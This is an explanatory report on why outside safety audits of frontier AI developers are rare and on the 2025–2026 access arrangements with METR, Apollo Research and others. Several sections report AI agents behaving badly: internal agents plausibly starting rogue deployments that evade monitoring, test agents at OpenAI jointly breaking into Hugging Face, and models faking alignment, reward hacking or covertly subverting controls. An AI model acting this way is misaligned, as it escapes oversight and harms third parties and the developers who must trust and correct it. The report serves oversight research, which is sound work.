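# Organisational safety audits of AI developers: why they are uncommon and what an audit would need to examine

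## What an organisational safety audit is

An organisational safety audit examines how a company keeps its products and operations from causing serious harm. A qualified outsider gathers evidence inside the company and judges its practices and claims against stated requirements. Aviation, food production and finance have long had outside examinations of this general kind. This report is about frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day. Outsiders have tested these companies' models fairly often but have much more rarely examined the companies themselves.

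A frontier developer usually publishes a safety framework, a policy covering the risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. It often publishes a system card with a major release, describing that system's properties and risks. Outsiders see far less of internal deployment, which is the company's use of its own AI systems, including unreleased ones, for work such as writing code and running experiments.

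The word "audit" has no settled meaning in this field. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses it for a formalised evaluation of an AI model, so a careful test of a single chatbot would count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) requires much more of an audit and distinguishes four terms that other writers often conflate. Verification means confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. Assessment covers work that involves either or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that other people can be confident that the organisation's information is accurate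 or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors both to check a company's claims and to judge what it does against outside standards, because a claim can be true but worthless. Their example is "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which a verifier could quickly confirm without making anyone safer or better informed. An audit that only checked claims would also favour the companies that promised least.

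Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that test AI systems or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have some stake in the demand for audits. This is relevant to their argument that the industry needs more audits, but it matters less for their definitions, which stay close to those that auditors in older fields already use.

### The parts of an audit

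*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the general reference for auditors in any industry. It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and using it to determine how far the organisation fulfils the audit criteria. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) similarly lists the elements of an audit as a relationship between three parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. Together, these accounts mean that every audit needs a subject, criteria, evidence, an independent examiner and a conclusion.

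According to ICAEW's *The five elements*, the subject of an audit has to be something an examiner can identify and measure consistently. An auditor could therefore examine whether the company completed its own release checklist for every model since January, but not "safety" in general. The auditor also has to set the scope, meaning the sites, teams, activities and dates covered, because a clean result for one department doesn't support any conclusion about another.

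Criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. ISO allows them to come from law, a published standard or the organisation's own policies. This freedom is a weak point for AI, because an auditor who uses a vague safety framework as the only criterion can give a careless company a clean result without making a mistake. ICAEW asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Completeness is the hardest of these to meet for AI, because the field has not agreed on what a full set of requirements for a frontier developer would contain.

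ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact and other information that the auditor can verify. If a company says in a system card that it monitors its models, that is a claim, which the auditor can check against evidence such as the monitoring logs and an interview with the engineer who is supposed to read them. Most such evidence is confidential, which is why Brundage and colleagues include "deep, secure access to non-public information" in their definition of frontier AI auditing.

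Accountants define independence by the roles of the parties involved rather than by the examiner's character. In ICAEW's account, a practitioner examines information, a responsible party answers for it, and intended users rely on the result. At least one of those users must be someone other than the responsible party. If managers hire an expert to review their safety work and only those managers read the report, the expert has provided advice rather than an audit.

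An audit's conclusion is a judgement on how far the evidence meets the criteria, so a list of observations is not enough. The auditor also has to indicate how much confidence the judgement deserves, which auditors call assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI companies, called AI Assurance Levels.

### Model, system and organisation

An examiner can apply these tools to a model, a system or an organisation. The model is the trained network alone, and examiners usually ask what it can do and what it tends to do. The system is the model together with everything around it in use, including the developer's standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, the tools the model can operate, monitoring and access controls. The organisation is the company that builds and runs both, including its decision-makers, incentives, security and habits.

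*Auditing large language models* (2023) proposed an earlier version of this division, with separate audits of governance, models and applications (the products that other firms build on a model). Governance audits examine process, while model and application audits examine performance, and the paper argues that the three give effective assurance only when coordinated. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses model, system and governance levels, which are closer to the present scheme, and compares what each costs. Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways round a model's safeguards. Governance changes slowly, and auditors can examine it with established methods, at lower cost and with less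 disruption to releases. These ratings are the paper's judgements and nobody has measured them, though the ordering seems plausible.

Brundage and colleagues divide the subject of an audit differently. They combine models and systems, keep governance, and add computing hardware because, they argue, a record of what a company's chips were doing can expose a training run that nobody mentioned. Their broader point is that examiners can go wrong by looking at one object and drawing a conclusion about another. They call this an abstraction error, which means treating a partial or simplified unit of analysis as enough to judge the whole.

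Northmere, an invented company, sells access to one AI model. Before the release, outside testers spend a month trying to get the model to help with a biological weapon, write working attack code and deceive its users, and it passes every test. Meanwhile, Northmere's engineers are running four hundred copies of the same model inside the company. They have switched off the filters because they slowed the work down, and have given the copies permission to change Northmere's own software, including the software that will train the next model. A program logs what the copies do, but nobody reads the logs. A customer would be wrong to infer from the testers' finding that Northmere has its AI under control, even though the finding is correct.

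Brundage and colleagues call this form of the error portfolio blindness: the examiner saw the most visible or best-behaved system and missed a riskier one elsewhere. They describe three others, and Northmere could supply them all:

- Configuration drift. A week after the tests Northmere connects the public product to a new tool, or relaxes a filter. The model is the same one, but the testers' result no longer describes what customers are using.
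- Safe components, unsafe assembly. The model refuses a harmful request in a chat window, yet carries it out when other software splits the task into many small steps. The reverse also happens, as strong controls can keep a worrying model at low risk.
- Mismatched security boundaries. Northmere guards its public interface well and its stored model weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards.

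An audit can be worth having without examining the whole company. Brundage and colleagues accept that a particular audit may concentrate on one component, provided that the auditor frames the conclusion in relation to the company as a whole. An auditor can also make the opposite error of assuming that a well-run organisation has safe models. A company could have a diligent safety committee, complete minutes and clear lines of responsibility, yet use capability tests that are too weak to detect anything. Gomez and colleagues argue that combining the levels reduces the gap between the true technical risk and what the company's overseers believe it to be.

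### Internal audits, reviews and third-party audits

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself or hires someone to do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest in the organisation, typically as a customer. For example, a bank that wants to build on a frontier model could send its own staff to inspect the developer. In a third-party audit, an independent auditing body examines the organisation. ISO counts government agencies and regulators as third parties.

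Internal audit is the first-party kind, but it is more serious than a company "checking its own homework". In the design Gomez and colleagues describe, internal auditors report directly to the board and have unrestricted access to internal information, which most outsiders never get. It also has the accountants' three parties, since ICAEW accepts management as the responsible party and the board as the user. A board can learn a great deal this way, but the public has less reason to rely on the result, because the board and management both answer for the company's success and outsiders may never see the report.

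Readers easily mistake an outside review of a company's own report for an audit. In such a review, the company writes an analysis of some risk and asks outsiders whether the reasoning holds up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. A reviewer can find flaws in the argument, and one who reads the confidential version can also judge whether the company's redactions were reasonable. But the review covers only the report. The company chose the question and assembled most of the evidence, so a reviewer will struggle to notice what the company left out.

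Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits at the lowest of their four grades. In the same paper, they write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist, and they concede that work at this grade would not qualify as an audit by the standards of some other fields. These statements are consistent only if the lowest grade is a starting point towards a full audit. In a full third-party audit, the outsider helps decide the questions, seeks evidence beyond what the company offers, and reaches a conclusion for readers outside the company.

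### Hard cases

A capability test that an outside laboratory runs before a release can be excellent work, with an independent examiner and real evidence, but it examines the model rather than the organisation. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard by which a model "passes" is also frequently implicit. METR, which runs such tests, has declined the title of auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight, and it cites the non-disclosure agreement that covered all of it.

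In a penetration test, a company hires skilled attackers to break into its own systems under agreed rules. A successful attack is very strong evidence of a weakness, because the testers have demonstrated it. But the company has no criterion to meet, since published standards for penetration testing mainly cover how to conduct the test. The testers report which weaknesses they found and which to fix first, and they don't normally judge whether the company's security as a whole is adequate. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the company is secure because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a real state-backed attacker might succeed where a simulated one did not.

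A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is harder to rule out. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and routines through which an organisation governs its AI. ISO classes certification as a third-party audit, and all five parts are present because a certifier examines the management system, compares the evidence with the standard's requirements and reaches a conclusion. Certification is therefore an audit, but its criteria are not complete enough for a safety audit of a frontier developer. The standard requires an organisation to have a process for handling risk and to follow it, but does not specify how dangerous a model may be before the company must stop. Northmere could follow an orderly process and still set the wrong limit. Gomez and colleagues reach a similar view of the security certificates that developers already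 hold. These support particular technical claims, but there is little evidence that assurance extends to governance across the company or to compliance with its safety framework.

Scorecards such as AI Lab Watch, SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index grade companies on their public safety policies. Like an organisational safety audit, they assess the whole company, use outside assessors, apply criteria and publish their conclusions, but they lack evidence of what happens inside. A grader who works from public documents mostly has the company's own claims, which an auditor would test, so a company that writes well and behaves badly can score well. The AI Safety Index is a partial exception, because it includes the judgements of experts who probably know things the companies have not published. Brundage and colleagues still distinguish this from an auditor's structured and explicit use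 of confidential information. Readers can't tell what private knowledge influenced a grade, or check that knowledge.

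## What outside examiners have been allowed to see

In December 2025, most outsiders who tested frontier AI had no more access to it than an ordinary customer. Brundage and colleagues describe practice at that time along seven dimensions: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, and scale together with independence. They relied on published documents where they could and otherwise on their own experience, because evaluators and companies nearly always work under confidential contracts. Readers can't check the claims based on experience, but few other people could have described those contracts.

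The paper sorts access into four types. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model reached an answer, such as its chain of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers). White-box access covers the model's weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including training data, source code, logs and company documents. An organisational audit depends mostly on outside-the-box access, and evaluators had very little of it. The deepest collaborations reported in the paper involved the American and British government testing institutes, METR, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Even these outsiders had received only some internal documents, chains of thought, model versions with the refusals removed, private assurances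 from the company, and one staff interview, which is little evidence for judging how a company makes decisions.

Companies also rarely gave evaluators more than a few weeks, and often only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. Evaluators had a fraction of the developer's staff and computing power, and they ran into mundane technical problems. Companies capped the number of queries they could send, some faults appeared only after hours of testing, and a provider under heavy demand might substitute a weaker model without telling anyone.

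Some system cards named the outside testers, others mentioned them only in general terms, and Google DeepMind often referred to outside assessment without naming the assessor. Each contract set its own scope, access and publication rights, and regulators rarely saw the terms. Nobody knew how long a finding stayed valid, because developers kept changing their systems after testing ended.

The scope of access matters most for an organisational audit, and Brundage and colleagues found that it was narrow. Outsiders with confidential access mostly tested whether models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks or tended to deceive. These outsiders seldom saw how a company governed itself or which systems it ran internally. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety or security culture. Companies had also made few claims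 precise enough for anyone to verify.

Two cases went slightly further. When METR analysed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max, it used private statements from OpenAI about its expectations and plans to judge the risk from later models. OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released publicly, and showed them earlier drafts. These outsiders learned something about OpenAI's reasoning, but OpenAI decided what to tell them.

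Participation was voluntary and uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent. The authors knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release. They estimate that the specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI. Evaluators had a reason to soften criticism, because upsetting a developer risked losing access to its next model.

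### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's first review, in October 2025, covered Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR examined Anthropic's method, evaluation results, information about how the company had deployed the models, and descriptions of the safeguards. METR also read an unredacted version of a safety document and could then state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. This is useful because readers normally can't tell whether redacted text contains a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

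METR continued this work into May 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's announcement at length, reports that METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports within a year. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had a narrower role. It published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and then began reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next, which Anthropic issued in August 2026.

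These reviews let outsiders see confidential evidence, but most of it still concerned models. The reviews therefore added little to what outsiders know about developers' governance and safety culture.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR ran a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, dealt with the AI agents that these companies use internally. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks with tools and little supervision. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going despite the company's security and monitoring.

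The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its work was progressing. METR ran its own tests on these models and on public ones. It also drew on a red-teaming exercise (a simulated attack) that outsiders had carried out inside Anthropic at an employee's initiative.

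METR grouped the evidence into means (the harmful actions that agents were able to take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

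The pilot examined companies rather than particular models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals rather than with each product release. An examiner working this way would have asked the invented company Northmere what the four hundred unwatched copies of its model were doing, but the testers of its public product had no reason to ask.

The publication terms were also better for METR than earlier ones, under which companies had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. In the pilot, METR wrote a private report for each participant, and each participant decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, for accuracy or to add information.

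METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed "to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its confidential information. In principle, a fifth company could have joined, disliked METR's findings and left without readers knowing. The companies with the worst results would have the strongest reason to leave, so readers can't treat the four that stayed as a fair sample of the industry. The option to leave also gave the four some bargaining power, because METR would have lost part of its report if one of them had left.

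Companies could redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it describes as subjective. METR states in its summary that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its decisions, including how readily it objected to redactions.

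In the same passage, METR says it left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. A careful author would drop weak and irrelevant claims anyway, but this test is neutral only if METR also applied it to flattering claims. METR also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the four companies, so a customer or regulator who wanted to know which had the weakest controls would get little help.

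METR stands by its conclusions despite all this, and its openness makes them easier to assess. Its finding that rogue deployments were plausible deserves more trust because the companies could not veto it, but readers have less reason to assume the report contains everything unfavourable METR learned. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

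### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI allowed three outsiders to investigate, two from METR and one from another AI safety non-profit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

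The investigators had far more material than three people could read in that time. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said afterwards that the agents often produced work that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The investigators had said that the AI agent searching the logs was unreliable, which affects some of their findings more than others. If the agent finds a message in which two of the attackers agree on a plan, a human can open the log and check it. But if the agent reports that it found no other serious misconduct, the human has to trust its search. The investigation is therefore stronger evidence for the misconduct it found than for the absence of other misconduct.

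The investigators saw internal records of a serious failure soon after it happened, which few outsiders had ever done at a frontier developer. But OpenAI let them in to study only that incident, and six days would not have been enough to examine how the company generally approves risky tests or whether managers had ignored earlier warnings.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing that AI companies embed outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day, pledging to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators and give them employee-level access, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, treats Anthropic's later arrangement with METR as fulfilling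 Amodei's proposal.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can use its internal systems, while an outside evaluator has to request documents and so mostly gets answers to questions it already knew to ask. Employees also come across things by accident, such as an argument in a chat channel or a colleague's complaint about a test that the team skipped. An auditor looking for problems that management hasn't noticed, or hasn't mentioned, needs some of the same chances to come across things by accident.

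The companies and evaluators then had to agree on terms. On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One of the principles would give the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because attackers could exploit a flaw announced before it is fixed. That reason is weaker for organisational findings, such as that a committee never met.

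Publication was the harder issue. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. Information about how a company trains a model can be valuable to a competitor and also necessary for judging the model's risks. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

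METR published its own proposals in October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions and limits on access. It also wrote that independent experimenters should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae quotes the company as saying its employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). The six may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

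METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the parties defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms give Anthropic noticeably less control than companies had over the Frontier Risk Report, from which they could remove any confidential information about themselves.

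METR is the only evaluator with this much access. CNA describes a scheme with three tiers:

- At the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio works on these terms, though Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and freedom after its current review.
- Evaluators at the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can dispute in public.
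- The highest tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

Anthropic was also arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, to test its models, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

According to Infobae, Anthropic set out four conditions for evaluating frontier models well: expertise, financial and operational independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. The expertise must include recognising when a test has failed, for example because the model was pretending to be aligned. An evaluator at the lowest tier does not meet the condition on publication, which implies that most of Anthropic's outside arrangements do not yet meet its own standard.

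Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to argue that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a collection of comments from security vendors. Banks have whole teams of examiners and processes that have been examined for decades. METR's six people would have to read a huge volume of internal documents and design their own tests, and anything they didn't reach would go unreviewed.

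Krell is right about coverage, but auditors in every field work from samples, and who picks the sample matters a great deal. A company that hands over a folder chooses the sample itself, while an evaluator with employee-like access can look for the awkward cases. Six people could therefore establish that a particular control had failed. They would struggle to show that Anthropic's controls work across the company, so readers should be wary of any broad reassurance from a team that small.

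More fundamentally, a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and decides which tier of access each evaluator gets.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies and evaluates AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies had signed in September.

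ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, intermediate versions of models, and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible. Each assessor gets only what its task requires, so the four arrangements differ a good deal from each other and from METR's at Anthropic.

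| Evaluator and company | Staff and length | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
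| METR at OpenAI | Work tied to one training run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI expects public reporting |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, safety documents, researchers who can explain them | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
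| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers working inside OpenAI | Model internals during training | Internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the most detailed terms. Apollo's stated aim is to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are falsifiable, which makes them an improvement on the vague assurances companies were giving in 2025.

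The rules about employees are more restrictive. OpenAI pre-approves the people Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusion.

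The confirmation rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge. Requiring Apollo to involve OpenAI in unapproved conversations is harder to defend in a safety examination. An employee who thinks managers are hiding a danger would have to let the company know about the conversation first, and many such employees would probably stay quiet.

METR's task at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in a single run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run and the agreed access, it can set its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR has also tested OpenAI's monitoring systems, and the two have provisionally agreed on a broader test.

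Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information about how test results influence OpenAI's decisions to release models, which is the closest the planned programme comes to examining governance.

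Goodfire's role looks more like technical consulting than an audit. Its primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models.

### Employee-like access and the terms OpenAI agreed

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," she said, referring to the messaging service where staff discuss their work. She considered interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator is missing.

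thezvi welcomed the four choices and the work they would do, but thought that the access was nothing like an employee's. He pointed to the short pilots, the missing Slack access and the limits on conversations. He also observed that none of the assessors would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For an organisational audit this is the most serious objection, and better access would not answer it. OpenAI could open every chat channel to an assessor and still have no audit if the assessor's task were to study one training run.

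Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the terms as a retreat from the pledge. One, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left he had watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why they were having those conversations when Altman had already committed publicly. The three had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, so they knew how OpenAI dealt with outsiders, though their dismissal gave them a grievance.

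Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and has given each of them different terms. It reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Apollo's announcement supports at least part of the criticism, since it refers to "scoped rules of access" and calls the project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations.

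OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

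This is a reasonable defence of starting with pilots but a much weaker one of the pledge, because Altman had promised a particular kind of access and Anthropic had announced something close to it a month earlier. The lack of an industry standard didn't prevent Anthropic from letting METR talk to its staff.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers from Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding as a result. Apollo could raise the matter publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Such a right lets readers tell whether a result is inconclusive because the question is hard or because evidence is missing. Apollo's four-month assessment runs until at least mid-March 2027, so its full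 conclusions are not expected soon.

### Which cases are organisational audits

None of these examinations fully meets the definition of an organisational safety audit. Among the finished ones, the Frontier Risk Report comes closest. METR, a separate organisation, examined companies using confidential evidence, reached a public conclusion and had control over the text. But it assessed how dangerous the companies' internal agents were, not whether the companies met stated requirements. For example, a requirement could have been that a named person reviews every serious alert about an internal agent within a day, and METR could then have said which of the four companies met it. The report also covered only one risk, and the companies supplied much of the information about their own practices.

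The August investigation covered an incident, and the OpenAI pilots cover models, training and tests. Apollo's work fits the definition of verification rather well, since it will check particular claims about OpenAI's models. Even if all four claims are true, OpenAI could still have a poor process for deciding when to release a model, or a habit of ignoring its staff.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic covers the company's practices and lets METR look for evidence and publish its conclusions. It could produce an organisational audit if METR also stated the requirements it was using, such as the commitments in Anthropic's safety framework, and reported how far the company met each one. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report by outside evaluators on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development, which worried people in the field. That report concerned the pace of research,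 which doesn't show whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

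## Why full audits are uncommon

Accountants audit every listed company each year because five conditions hold: the law and investors demand the audit, accounting standards supply the criteria, many trained people can do the work, the company has to open its books, and the company pays for the audit. None of these conditions fully holds for frontier AI developers. Weak demand and limited access explain most of the shortage of audits. Competent auditors are also scarce, but for years companies gave even the available auditors very little to examine. A lack of criteria makes an audit less informative but does not prevent it, and an audit would cost little compared with the sums these companies raise.

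### The 2024 dispute over auditors and access

In a public online discussion of Anthropic's safety framework in 2024, one commenter suggested that a more ambitious framework would include strong third-party auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that they knew of no third party that could currently perform such an audit, and called it a "fabricated option", meaning a choice that people wrongly imagine they have. Anthropic had promised to ask outside experts for comments on its reports about capabilities and safeguards, and to fund new evaluators. The employee thought this was about as much as anyone could do for the time being.

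The employee's evidence was METR's statement that it was not an auditor. A critic pointed out that METR had given its reasons in the same statement, and that most of them were within the companies' control. METR was bound by the non-disclosure agreement and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. METR noted that it could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never received the version that OpenAI released. The critic said Anthropic could give METR better access before a release and let it publish what it found. An audit could also examine security or procedures, where an evaluator's skill at testing models matters less.

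A METR commenter then partly agreed with both. METR was short of people and could not promise thorough evaluations to every leading developer at short notice. But the commenter considered companies' willingness to share access and information "a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise". This was especially true of less intensive work, such as commenting on a draft safety framework, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe its processes.

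The Anthropic employee was right that nobody in 2024 could have audited the whole company. But the lack of access may have caused the lack of qualified auditors, because auditors can't gain experience at companies that won't let them in, and donors have little reason to pay for staff with nothing to inspect. METR listed both its success in hiring and companies' willingness to give access among the factors that would decide its expansion. As an evaluator, METR also stood to gain from more access, so its commenter was not a neutral judge. Still, the cheaper tasks on the commenter's list depended far more on companies' permission than on a mature auditing profession.

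### What the access of autumn 2026 adds

Later work supports the commenter's point about those smaller tasks. METR's *Updates* describe an exercise from March 2026 in which one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities there too. Neither exercise was an audit, but one or two people found weaknesses that the companies had apparently missed, so a very small team with inside access could do useful work.

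The events of September and October are a rougher test of the wider claim. The supply of qualified evaluators can hardly have changed between Amodei's essay on 12 September and Anthropic's announcement on 15 October, but Anthropic's terms apparently did. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people with knowledge of the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved past this demand. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. If the anonymous sources are right, Anthropic relaxed an important restriction within days, without waiting for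 a new standard or a larger pool of auditors, which means the restriction had been a choice.

This favours METR's side of the dispute, though the comparison is imperfect. By 2026 METR had more money and a record of reviewing Anthropic's reports, so Anthropic was giving access to a better auditor than the one its employee had doubted in 2024. Wider access also makes the shortage of people matter more, because evaluators have more to read. Six people with employee-like access to Anthropic already have more material than they can cover.

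### How large the evaluators are

Raising money has recently become easier, at least for METR. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, a figure from METR's tax filing. Donors may pay their commitments over several years, so METR's annual income has not necessarily grown fivefold.

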